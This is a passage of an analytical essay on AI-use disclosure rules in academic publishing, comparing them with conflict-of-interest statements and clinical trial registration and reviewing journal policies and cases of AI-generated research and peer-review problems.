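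İlter's corrected audit had only 326 doubtful references. He declares that Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, helped to prepare the verdicts and that he reviewed them. That passage gives no model version or prompt, but he archived the verdict on every reference and the basis for it, so readers can look up any of the 326. He found the error in his first version through a similar check, going back to the citation strings his software had extracted after a reader asked how the 17% fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures.

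## What older disclosure rules did for research

Nobody has measured whether AI declarations reduce errors in published research, but researchers have long studied two older disclosure rules. Medical journals require authors to declare conflicts of interest, such as payments from a company whose drug they are testing. Journals and the laws of many countries also require researchers to register a clinical trial, which means publishing its plan before it starts. Declaring conflicts seems to have changed little about how people judge research, but registration may have changed the results of trials.

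### Advisers who admit a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when an adviser has a reason to mislead and the listener knows it. They had 147 students guess the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $27. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value in writing. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one group, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser earned more from a high guess.

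Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, hidden | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
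| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved their guesses about $2.50 further from the advice, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and this adjustment was not statistically significant. The estimators also earned less, but that drop was just short of significance too.

Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate, which he calls strategic exaggeration. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Listeners discount too little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Don Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. The suggestions shifted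 the students' answers just as much when the students had been warned that the source of the suggestions wanted a high answer.

The coin study was flawed because even honest advisers undervalued the jars, so an estimator who distrusted inflated advice could end up further from the truth. Cain's next study used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which its 261 participants judged more accurately. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when they hid this incentive and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but Cain reports that disclosure still affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

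Later experiments support the finding about advisers better than the finding about listeners. The entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one direct repeat of the team's 2011 follow-up. In that 2019 study, Sunita Sah reproduced the main result but found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners less accurate. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that their advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

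An author resembles the coin adviser in one respect, since she gains when an editor thinks highly of her paper. If moral licensing applies to AI declarations, an author who has disclosed that an LLM wrote her code may feel that the reviewer has had fair warning and test the code less carefully, even though the declaration is meant to deter carelessness. This is speculation, but a journal could test it by comparing the code of authors who saw a disclosure question before their analysis with that of authors who did not. Strategic exaggeration carries over less well, because a coin adviser can add $4 without penalty, while an author has to defend an inflated claim to reviewers.

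### Reviewers and doctors who read the declaration

A declaration can also fail because its readers do nothing with it. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested this at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. Between 2014 and 2018, they randomly chose which reviewers of a manuscript would see its authors' conflict-of-interest statements. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. The main analysis compared reviews of the same manuscript by people who had and had not seen the statements.

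Reviewers who saw the conflict-of-interest statements rated papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.70 among those who did not. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so disclosure did not lower the ratings. Editors at the journal had said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of that size. Most reviewers remembered seeing the statements, considered conflicts a serious problem and believed they knew how to allow for them.

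Many of the declared conflicts would have caused little concern. Of the 525 manuscripts that reported one, only 115 named a company as a source of money, and 140 named a government. But the result for company-funded papers was much the same, with a difference of 0.03 points and a margin of error that rules out a drop of more than about a quarter of a point. Løberg, commenting in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020), suggests that a conflict may affect a study's credibility rather than ratings of its quality. This is possible, though reviewers also rated whether the authors had interpreted their results objectively, and those scores hardly differed either. John and colleagues did not analyse the written comments, and they could not test whether editors use disclosure statements because the editors saw all of them.

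Doctors have reacted more strongly in experiments. In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 internists read abstracts about three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three abstracts, which varied at random in the rigour of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. A summary from NEJM reports that the doctors recognised the stronger methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had passed the stronger trials. But even after the analysis allowed for the actual quality of the methods, they considered company-funded trials less rigorous, had less confidence in them and were less willing to act on them.

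The Incidental Economist argues that such a discount may be rational, because readers cannot see whether a company withheld data or hired a ghostwriter, although nobody knows how large the discount should be. Studies of other doctors, however, did not find a clear discount. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable they judged a trial to be. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

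John and colleagues suggest why experiments may overstate the effect. Participants often read several short abstracts in a row, so the funding statement stands out, and they know that doctors are supposed to distrust industry money. A real reviewer reads one long manuscript. The experiments in which people trusted AI users less may also overstate the effect. If so, declaring AI use may hurt a paper's chances less than authors fear, at least where declarations have become routine. It may also lead reviewers to examine the paper less closely than editors expect.

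AI declarations differ from funding statements in two ways. Company funding tends to bias results towards the company's product, so readers know which way to adjust, whereas an LLM's coding mistake could shift results in either direction. But an AI declaration can direct reviewers to a specific file, as in "an LLM wrote the script that merges the patient records", while a funding statement applies to the whole paper. John and colleagues also point out that nobody tells reviewers how to respond to a conflict of interest. Journals could avoid repeating that mistake by telling reviewers to request the script whenever authors declare AI-written analysis code.

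### Payments that companies report

For a long time, an editor who doubted a statement of "no conflicts" had little to compare it with. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) was limited to data on payments by seven drug companies, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. US law now requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to physicians, and the government publishes them in the Open Payments database. Anyone can look up an American doctor by name and compare the entry with what she declared.

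Researchers who did this found many mismatches:

- Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, checked 149 authors of eye-care guidelines who had declared no financial interests. Companies had reported payments to 81 of them (54%).
- *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* found 149 American physician authors who had received more than $100. Of these, 101 had explicitly declared that they had no conflict, and only 28 had declared one.
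- Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, found inconsistencies for 482 of 1,380 authors (35%) at an orthopaedic surgery conference.

Some of these authors probably broke no rule. A company may have bought a doctor lunch while she was working on something unrelated. Of the pelvic mesh authors who declared no conflict, 54 had received $1,000 or less. Compliance looks better when researchers count only relevant payments. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, a study of research on bowel disease, found that 89 of the 116 authors with relevant payments (77%) had disclosed all of them.

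A public database of company payments now lets an investigator give an author a company's name, an amount and a date, and the author can explain or dispute each one. But an author whose text an AI detector has flagged gets only a score. Still, the payments database has not made authors' disclosures accurate, perhaps because nobody routinely consults it before publication. Outside researchers make most of the comparisons between disclosures and payment records, when the guideline or paper is already in use. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI declarations because no public database of AI use exists.

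### Declaring the plan before the result

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers publish what they will measure in a trial registry, which records the date. They name a primary outcome, which is the main result they will use to judge the treatment, and usually several secondary outcomes.

The date matters because researchers who have seen their data can choose what to emphasise. Suppose that a useless heart drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome, and that a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one looks like a success is

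1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Researchers who pick their main outcome after the trial can report a success 40% of the time, compared with 5% if they have to name it in advance. A sentence written afterwards, such as "our main outcome was hospital admissions", doesn't prevent this, because they could have written it about whichever outcome came out best.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

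Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those outcomes as their main results, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

Anything else that changed around 2000, when registration began, could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a switch from placebos to tougher comparison treatments as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, and journals had adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin decline to call the relationship causal.

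The choice of outcome explains little of the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit. Earlier trials may have more often measured something easier to change than survival, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. But the share also fell among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke. By a rough count from the study's list, seven of 14 such trials found a benefit in the earlier period and one of 21 in the later. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell how much from 55 trials.

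### Registered outcomes that changed anyway

Registration did not stop researchers from changing which outcomes they reported. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the pre-trial plan, using the full protocol if they could find one and the registry entry otherwise. They accepted any change that the authors openly declared, as CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, allows.

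Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusions, and many of the changes surely didn't. But they cite an earlier review in which outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where researchers had examined this.

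Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair reason to change a plan, but it doesn't justify hiding the change. *NEJM* said interested readers could compare the paper with the plan themselves, though each comparison had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours.

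These findings can be reconciled with those from the NHLBI trials. A registry makes outcome switching detectable, which gives researchers a reason to keep to their plan if they expect someone to check. The NHLBI helped run most of its later trials, so someone besides the authors knew what they had promised to measure. At the five journals, apparently nobody reliably compared papers with their registered plans before publication.

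### AI declarations against the same conditions

Judging from the history of these rules, disclosure seems most likely to change behaviour when the author makes a specific claim before she knows the result, a record outside her control preserves the relevant facts, and someone compares that record with the paper. The evidence is limited, because only the NHLBI trials come close to meeting all these conditions and the cause of the change in those trials is disputed.

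| Rule | Specific claim | Date before the result | Independent record | Someone who compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statement alone | Usually | No | No | No |
| The same statement by a US physician | Usually | No | Open Payments | Outside researchers, usually after publication |
| Trial registration | Yes, if the entry is precise | Yes | Public registry | Editors, unreliably |
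| Typical AI declaration | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |

Most AI declarations are too vague to check. "We used ChatGPT to improve readability" fits almost anything the author might have done. The claim that a model mislabelled 22 of 432 harmless posts is specific enough that anyone with the posts and labels can check whether it is wrong.

The date of a disclosure matters only where an author could make a different choice after seeing the result. It is irrelevant if a chatbot only translated the paper, but it matters a great deal when an LLM labels the data, because choosing among ten prompts after seeing the results is much like choosing among ten outcomes. Ten prompts applied to the same posts will give similar answers, so the risk of a false finding would be below the 40% expected from ten independent tests, but it could still be well above 5%. Publishing the model, the prompt and the hypothesis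 in advance would remove that choice. The comparison with trial registration is close here, but weaker for exploratory work with a coding agent, where the researcher may not know in advance what she will ask for.

Checks for fabricated references, such as ICLR's, don't depend on a declaration because bibliographic databases provide an independent record. Most other uses of AI have no comparable record that an editor can check. The company behind a chatbot may have a log of what an author asked it to do, but an editor cannot look it up as they could look up a payment.

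Comparing also takes time, as Goldacre's COMPare team found. At a conference the size of ICLR, spending even one hour on each submission would take a full-time employee about ten years. A random audit of 2% would cover about 390 papers and take between 390 and 2,700 hours at that team's pace. A 2% chance of exposure would be enough to persuade the author in the earlier example to declare her AI use. But an audit creates that chance only if the auditor has a record that would show undeclared use.

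## Whether to require, narrow or replace disclosure

Medical editors have drawn opposite conclusions from the same low disclosure rates. By October 2026 the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) no longer required authors to declare the use of AI in writing. In November the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) reported that every paper it publishes must now include an AI statement. The JAMA Network has banned some uses, and another proposal would make declarations compulsory for some tasks and optional for others.

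### Dropping the rule for writing

In November 2024, JACC still had the usual policy of requiring authors to disclose AI use in writing, and the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) reported a call for more policies like it. JACC has since dropped the requirement, and its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, explained the new position in a 2026 editorial, *AI in medical writing: why JACC does not require disclosure*. According to Cademartiri (2026), in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, the editorial mainly distinguishes between AI used for writing, which it treats as a tool, and AI used to conduct research, which it treats as a method that authors must report.

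The case for this position, which Krumholz's supporters make in slightly different ways, goes roughly like this:

1. A journal should require a declaration only if it helps somebody judge whether the paper is sound.
2. Knowing that an LLM worked on the prose doesn't help, because editors and reviewers have to check the evidence and references anyway.
3. The requirement burdens honest authors, while dishonest ones leave the box blank.
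4. **Thus:** journals should not require authors to declare writing use.

In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026), Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, defends the second and third premises. He argues that people misspecify models and cite the wrong papers at least as often as AI does, though he gives no figures. He considers enforcement impossible because a detector cannot establish whether an author asked an LLM for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself. He also expects declarations to cause suspicion either way, since a reviewer may distrust a paper that declares AI use and may assume that an author who declares none is lying.

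The enforcement argument also applies to JACC's rule on AI use in research, which the journal keeps. Detectors can catch some AI-written prose, but editors have no comparable test for AI-written analysis scripts. If journals should drop every requirement they cannot enforce, they should drop the rule on research use first. JACC's position therefore depends on the second premise, that using AI for writing has little bearing on whether the findings are right.

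Hosseini and colleagues offer a better reason for treating the two uses differently. To help a reader evaluate a claim, a declaration of writing help would have to identify the affected sentences, the tool and the prompt. Authors are unlikely to keep such a record, so they make a general statement that ChatGPT improved readability. Research use is often easier to describe precisely. A script, for example, is a separate file that the author can name in one sentence and share.

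It is less clear how far the exemption should reach. Hosseini and colleagues exempt only the revision of existing text. They worry that newly generated text may reuse earlier authors' ideas without credit, and they think the distinction is workable because a chatbot does what the user requests. Cademartiri thinks nobody can reliably separate minor editing from substantial rewriting, and he considers helping to organise an argument a legitimate use of AI in writing. A chatbot that drafts the whole discussion section has interpreted the results, even if the author thinks of it as a writing tool. Krumholz probably doesn't intend to exempt this, since JACC (2025) presents his view of AI in writing as "a tool, not a ghostwriter". But a rule that exempts "writing" needs to exclude such drafting explicitly.

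Stefanacci (2026), in *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, would replace the yes-or-no declaration of AI use with the author's accountability for everything in the paper. He objects that "AI was used" describes both an expert who directed and corrected several drafts and someone who submitted the first output unedited. He cites the calculator as a precedent, since nobody marks down a study for using software to compute a regression.

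That precedent supports his point about stigma but not his point about disclosure. ICMJE recommends that authors name their statistical software and its version, and readers can usually expect the same software to give the same result when run again. Holding an author accountable also does little to help her notice that her script has dropped patients.

### Keeping the rule and making it precise

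JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, begins its defence of disclosure with reviewers' limited time. Leung (2026) argues in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* that reviewers can concentrate on the science if they know what the AI did, where the authors used it and who verified the results. She wants authors to report their use of AI in research in the methods section, alongside their other instruments. She advises authors who are in doubt to disclose, because an omission discovered later is harder to explain.

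JMIR now asks authors a dedicated question about generative AI when they submit and again when they resubmit, and it publishes the disclosure, according to a policy note by JMIR Publications (2023, updated October 2026).

Leung and Krumholz disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Leung's strongest reasons for disclosure concern data and analysis, and Krumholz also wants AI use in those areas described fully in the methods. For AI use in writing, Leung's argument depends on reviewers using the information well. Her comparison with conflict-of-interest statements weakens that argument, because reviewers in the emergency-medicine trial who saw such statements rated papers about the same as reviewers who did not.

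Alex Glynn's argument in *The case for universal artificial intelligence declaration* (2024) does cover writing. LLMs can produce false statements that sound plausible, so authors must check the text, and Glynn holds that readers must also know an LLM was used "so that they may apply their own scrutiny". His precedent is the declaration of conflicts of interest. He would therefore answer JACC's complaint about blurred boundaries by removing the exemption for light editing.

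JCI has adopted something close to this. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) state that authors must name the tools and the tasks, and that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Their own declaration is admirably honest, but it shows that a universal rule can produce details with no obvious use to readers. They disclose that one of them used Google searches, which provide AI overviews, on 2 October 2026.

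Jackson and colleagues also describe the requirement as a first step towards understanding how researchers use these tools. An anonymous survey would probably serve that purpose better, because authors would have less reason to hide anything.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* uses George Akerlof's 1970 model of adverse selection to argue that voluntary disclosure will not settle on a workable standard. In that model, buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw from the market. If readers similarly cannot tell careful AI use from careless use, they may lower their trust in every paper that declares AI use, and careful authors will stop declaring it. The argument is sound for voluntary disclosure, but requiring disclosure doesn't remove the problem, because a careless author can still describe herself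 as careful.

Hosseini and colleagues are less worried about this because they want voluntary declarations only for writing help. They propose checkboxes for tasks such as grammar and style that would be visible only after publication. This would protect authors from prejudice during review, but the editor could not use the information.

### Prohibiting some uses

A declaration does not help if the use itself makes the material unfit to publish. That is the reasoning behind a ban, and the JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance applies it to several kinds of content. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) describes a table of permitted and forbidden uses and a rationale for the prohibitions. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports these details:

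- Authors may not use AI to generate or format references. JAMA recommends ordinary reference-management software.
- They may not use it to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments.
- They may not use it to create or alter clinical images, illustrations, video or audio, unless this is part of the research method and they disclose it. Uniform changes to brightness or contrast are acceptable with disclosure if the authors keep the originals.
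- They may not use it to help write their replies to reviewers and editors.

RheumNow's author declares that he used AI to research and organise the summary. This disclosure supports Glynn's position because it gives anyone planning a submission a reason to check the details against JAMA's own table.

The case for the image ban is strong. A photograph of a rash is evidence about a patient, and if an AI has redrawn the rash, readers can't rely on the image as evidence even if the caption discloses the change.

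The ban on generating references is harder to justify as a separate rule. An editor who looks up a real, relevant paper cannot tell whether the author found it through a chatbot or a library database. She can enforce the ban only when a reference is fabricated or wrong, and she could act on those errors without the ban. Recent models also invent references much less often than the ones that caused the problem, although authors may still be using older tools. The ban on formatting references is more sensible than it looks, because an LLM that retypes fifty references could change a name or a year in any of them, while a reference manager works from stored records.

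Whether JAMA's rule on opinion pieces is justified depends on what the pieces are for. According to RheumNow, editors had noticed a surge of opinion articles and letters, often from people with no expertise in the subject and presumably drafted with AI. The guidance now gives priority to human insight in these formats. Stefanacci's own experience counts against the rule. In 2023 he published a letter about AI in geriatric medicine that ChatGPT had written almost entirely from a single prompt. He changed one word, because the chatbot had called a commentary a review. He considers writing the prompt and checking the output to be his scholarship, and if the letter was accurate and useful, its readers lost little. But if a journal prints letters to learn what its readers think, it has some reason to want them in the readers' own words.

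This ban is easier to enforce than most disclosure rules, because detectors are best at recognising prose that an LLM wrote from scratch. But it gives anyone who breaks it a reason to lie. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* makes this point about reviewers, who cannot acknowledge using AI where a journal forbids it and cannot prove that they didn't use it, and the same is now true of letter writers at JAMA.

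### Sorting by task

The remaining option is to vary the disclosure rule by task. Mohapatra and Pruthi derive three levels from the ratings in their survey of computer scientists. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that averaged at least 3.5 out of 5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional below that. Only three tasks would require disclosure: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Disclosure would be recommended for code, translation, data cleaning and drafting, and optional for language editing and finding literature.

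The principle is right, but ratings of what colleagues expect are a poor measure of how a task can affect the findings. Researchers still have to test a hypothesis that a chatbot proposes, but a faulty script can spoil that test, and its author would not have to disclose the use of AI. The cut-offs are also fragile. Proposing hypotheses scored 3.54, only 0.04 above the cut-off for mandatory disclosure. Low human involvement raised ratings by 0.49 on average, which would take translation from 3.31 to 3.80 and make disclosure mandatory, but would leave code just short, at 3.45.

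In *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) propose a test closer to the purpose of disclosure. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough*, their test makes disclosure mandatory when AI use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shapes the text. Disclosure is optional for editing, brainstorming and finding references, and unnecessary for incidental help such as a suggested phrase. Regression code clearly meets the test for mandatory disclosure. Translation is again hard to classify, because it shapes every sentence of the text but resembles editing.

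Mohapatra and Pruthi also provide a template in which authors list the mandatory tasks for which they used AI and those for which they did not, add any recommended ones, and explain how they reviewed the output. The explanation has to fit the study, so it is harder to copy than a stock statement like the 95 identical ones at ICLR.

Their own declaration follows the template. It says that they used Claude Code, a coding agent, to help speed up the software that extracted disclosure statements, and that they checked the code by hand. It doesn't mention Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM that found and labelled those 13,867 statements, although labelling mistakes could directly affect the results. They describe that use in the methods section, and report that the model scored about 91% against human labels of the tasks. Readers therefore learn the most important facts from the methods, where JACC would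 have required them, and could have managed without the separate statement.

### The epidemiologist's paper again

The table applies JACC's and JAMA's rules, as others report them, to the study of night shifts and blood pressure. It adds Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal for comparison.

| Use | JACC | JAMA Network | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Nothing, probably | Acknowledgements | Recommended |
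| Literature search | Nothing, unless the search was part of the study | Acknowledgements | Optional for finding papers, recommended for summarising them |
| Regression code | Methods | Methods | Recommended |
| Grammar check | Nothing | Nothing | Optional |

JACC and JAMA agree on the code and the grammar check but differ on the translation and the search. JAMA would require the epidemiologist to give each tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates she used it and what it did, and to confirm that she takes responsibility for the content. She could use the AI search tool to find studies but not to build the reference list.

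JACC's supporters could reply that a reviewer should object to an overconfident sentence whether or not a chatbot translated it. "Night shifts cause high blood pressure" should be caught this way, by a reviewer who can see that the study only observed nurses. But if the Portuguese methods section defined a night worker as someone with three night shifts a week and the English version said three a month, the reviewer would see nothing wrong, and anyone who tried to repeat the study would recruit the wrong nurses. An editor who knew about the translation could have a Portuguese speaker compare the definitions and tables, which might take an hour. Translation therefore seems worth declaring to the editor, even under a rule that exempts other writing help.

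After the first round of review, JAMA's rules become harder for an author who needs help writing in English. She may use a chatbot to translate the whole paper, but according to RheumNow, she may not use AI to help with her replies to the reviewers. If she needed help with the paper, she will surely need it with the replies, where a misunderstanding could keep the paper from being published.

### Evidence and the purpose of authorship

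An experiment could settle much of the dispute between JACC and the defenders of disclosure. A journal could plant translation errors in manuscripts, tell half the reviewers that a chatbot had translated the text, and count how many errors each group found. If the informed reviewers found no more, the case for declaring translation would be much weaker. Researchers could also measure how often current tools invent or alter references, since the value of JAMA's reference ban depends on it, and test Turner's claim that people make as many mistakes as AI. If he is right about code, journals should ask all authors how they tested their scripts, including those who wrote the scripts themselves.

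The two sides disagree less than one might expect about the facts of enforcement. *Putting the pencil down*, by a co-editor of a veterinary journal, concedes that editors cannot assess whether authors answer truthfully, but still holds that authors must disclose how they used AI in writing. Turner himself requires AI declarations from his students because he wants to know what they practised, although he is increasingly unsure how much the statements reveal. Disclosure that cannot be checked can still be useful if most people answer honestly and someone needs the information.

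Experiments can't settle whether authors owe readers an account of who chose the words. Hosseini and colleagues compare writing tools to the post office in a study that collects samples by mail, because both are indispensable but not worth acknowledging. That seems right for an epidemiologist, whose contribution is a finding, but wrong for a philosopher or a letter writer, whose wording may be a large part of what the journal is publishing. A medical journal can therefore reasonably have a stricter disclosure rule for opinion pieces than for trials.

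## Authorship and records when AI does most of the work

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, which computer scientists had been trying to do for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

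The *European Journal of International Law* would reject a law paper written this way, because it turns down work in which the AI did as much of the work as a co-author would. ICMJE's conditions for authorship are easier to meet. Checking and simplifying a difficult proof is probably a substantial contribution, and all three authors can approve the paper and take responsibility for it.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave a fuller account of such a collaboration in October. Their paper concerns two old problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could substantially beat the textbook methods, and the paper refutes that assumption for both. Its abstract credits Claude with discovering the algorithm, and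 a section at the end describes what happened:

1. An Anthropic employee had an internal research model verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model developed the algorithm instead, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input.
2. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two authors under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.
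3. The authors simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. They replaced one of the steps Anthropic had shared with results already in the literature, and derived a version that answers queries one at a time.
4. After they had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results in Lean.

A rule requiring disclosure of only the tool and its purpose would have produced almost none of this information. The confidentiality agreement and the offer of payment matter to readers for the same reason drug company funding does. The authors presumably know about the original session only from Anthropic, since they did not run it. A reader who saw only the byline would credit two professors with a discovery they say Claude made.

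Other recent statements are less informative. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges that two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs", so a reader cannot tell which proofs or how much the models contributed. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) is nearly as brief but much clearer. The authors had proved that a network contains slightly fewer than *k* spanning trees of a certain kind. GPT-6 Astra suggested that all *k* were possible and supplied an approach, and the authors built a proof with a substantially different structure. A reader can therefore credit the model with the stronger theorem and the authors with most of the published proof.

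*The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) recommends a plain acknowledgement that AI was used as a tool, and a separate, more specific sentence crediting the AI with an idea only when the idea came from it. This would help mathematicians who used a chatbot to look up a lemma and worry that readers will take "we used AI" as an admission that the AI had the idea.

### A conference that required AI authors

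Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as first author and allowed people as co-authors. The organisers wanted to study AI-led research, which is difficult while journals ban AI authors and researchers hide how they use AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete, and accepted 48.

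Authors had to fill in a form on the AI's contribution at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four categories:

- A: people did at least 95% of the work.
- B: people did between 50% and 95%.
- C: the AI did between 50% and 95%.
- D: the AI did at least 95%.

Authors chose D at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human input. The evidence is weak because 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could be due to chance. The share of papers with C or D at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

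It is also unclear what the percentages measure. In the work behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper, the AI produced far more text than two people could have typed, so it did well over 95% of the work by volume. The figure would be different if it were based on the share of the printed theorems that the authors derived themselves. Two honest teams could therefore work in the same way and choose different letters.

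The forms are still more useful than most declarations because they separate the stages. They show that people were more involved in hypotheses and design and left more of the analysis and writing to the AI, so a reviewer would know to start with the analysis. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist.

However, the conference also shows that disclosure does little to ensure that authors check their work. Every complete submission included a detailed account of the AI's role, but a software search of the web matched every reference in only 111 of the 253 papers. Some of the unmatched references may have been real, and the AI models dated from 2025. Still, authors who had declared that an AI wrote most of their paper had an obvious reason to look up its references.

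Other venues credit similar work differently. A team used an AI system called The Agentic Scientist to automate parts of a study, then verified and edited the result. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the paper. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes that paper as the work of human researchers using a tool, and holds them responsible for its claims and its disclosure. At Agents4Science, a paper produced in a similar way could have listed the AI as first author. Because the byline depends partly on the venue's rules, it does not reliably show who did what.

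### Kretschmer's case for detail

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed AI disclosure. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he argues that mathematicians never had to make research ethics a central issue because readers could rely on proofs instead of trusting authors. He thinks the field needs rules like those the experimental sciences adopted after their own crises, now that LLMs can produce proofs in bulk. As a general principle, he recommends that authors in doubt give more detail than strictly necessary.

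Kretschmer's sense of urgency comes from helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, he judged at least 12 to be low-quality and heavily AI-generated. Half of those were easy to dismiss. The rest were harder to spot, including one that got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA lets reviewers decide whether to read past the tenth page. In one case the authors admitted, when replying to reviewers, that they had never read their own paper. They were testing whether an AI-written submission could pass peer review, and planned to use the reviews to train their model.

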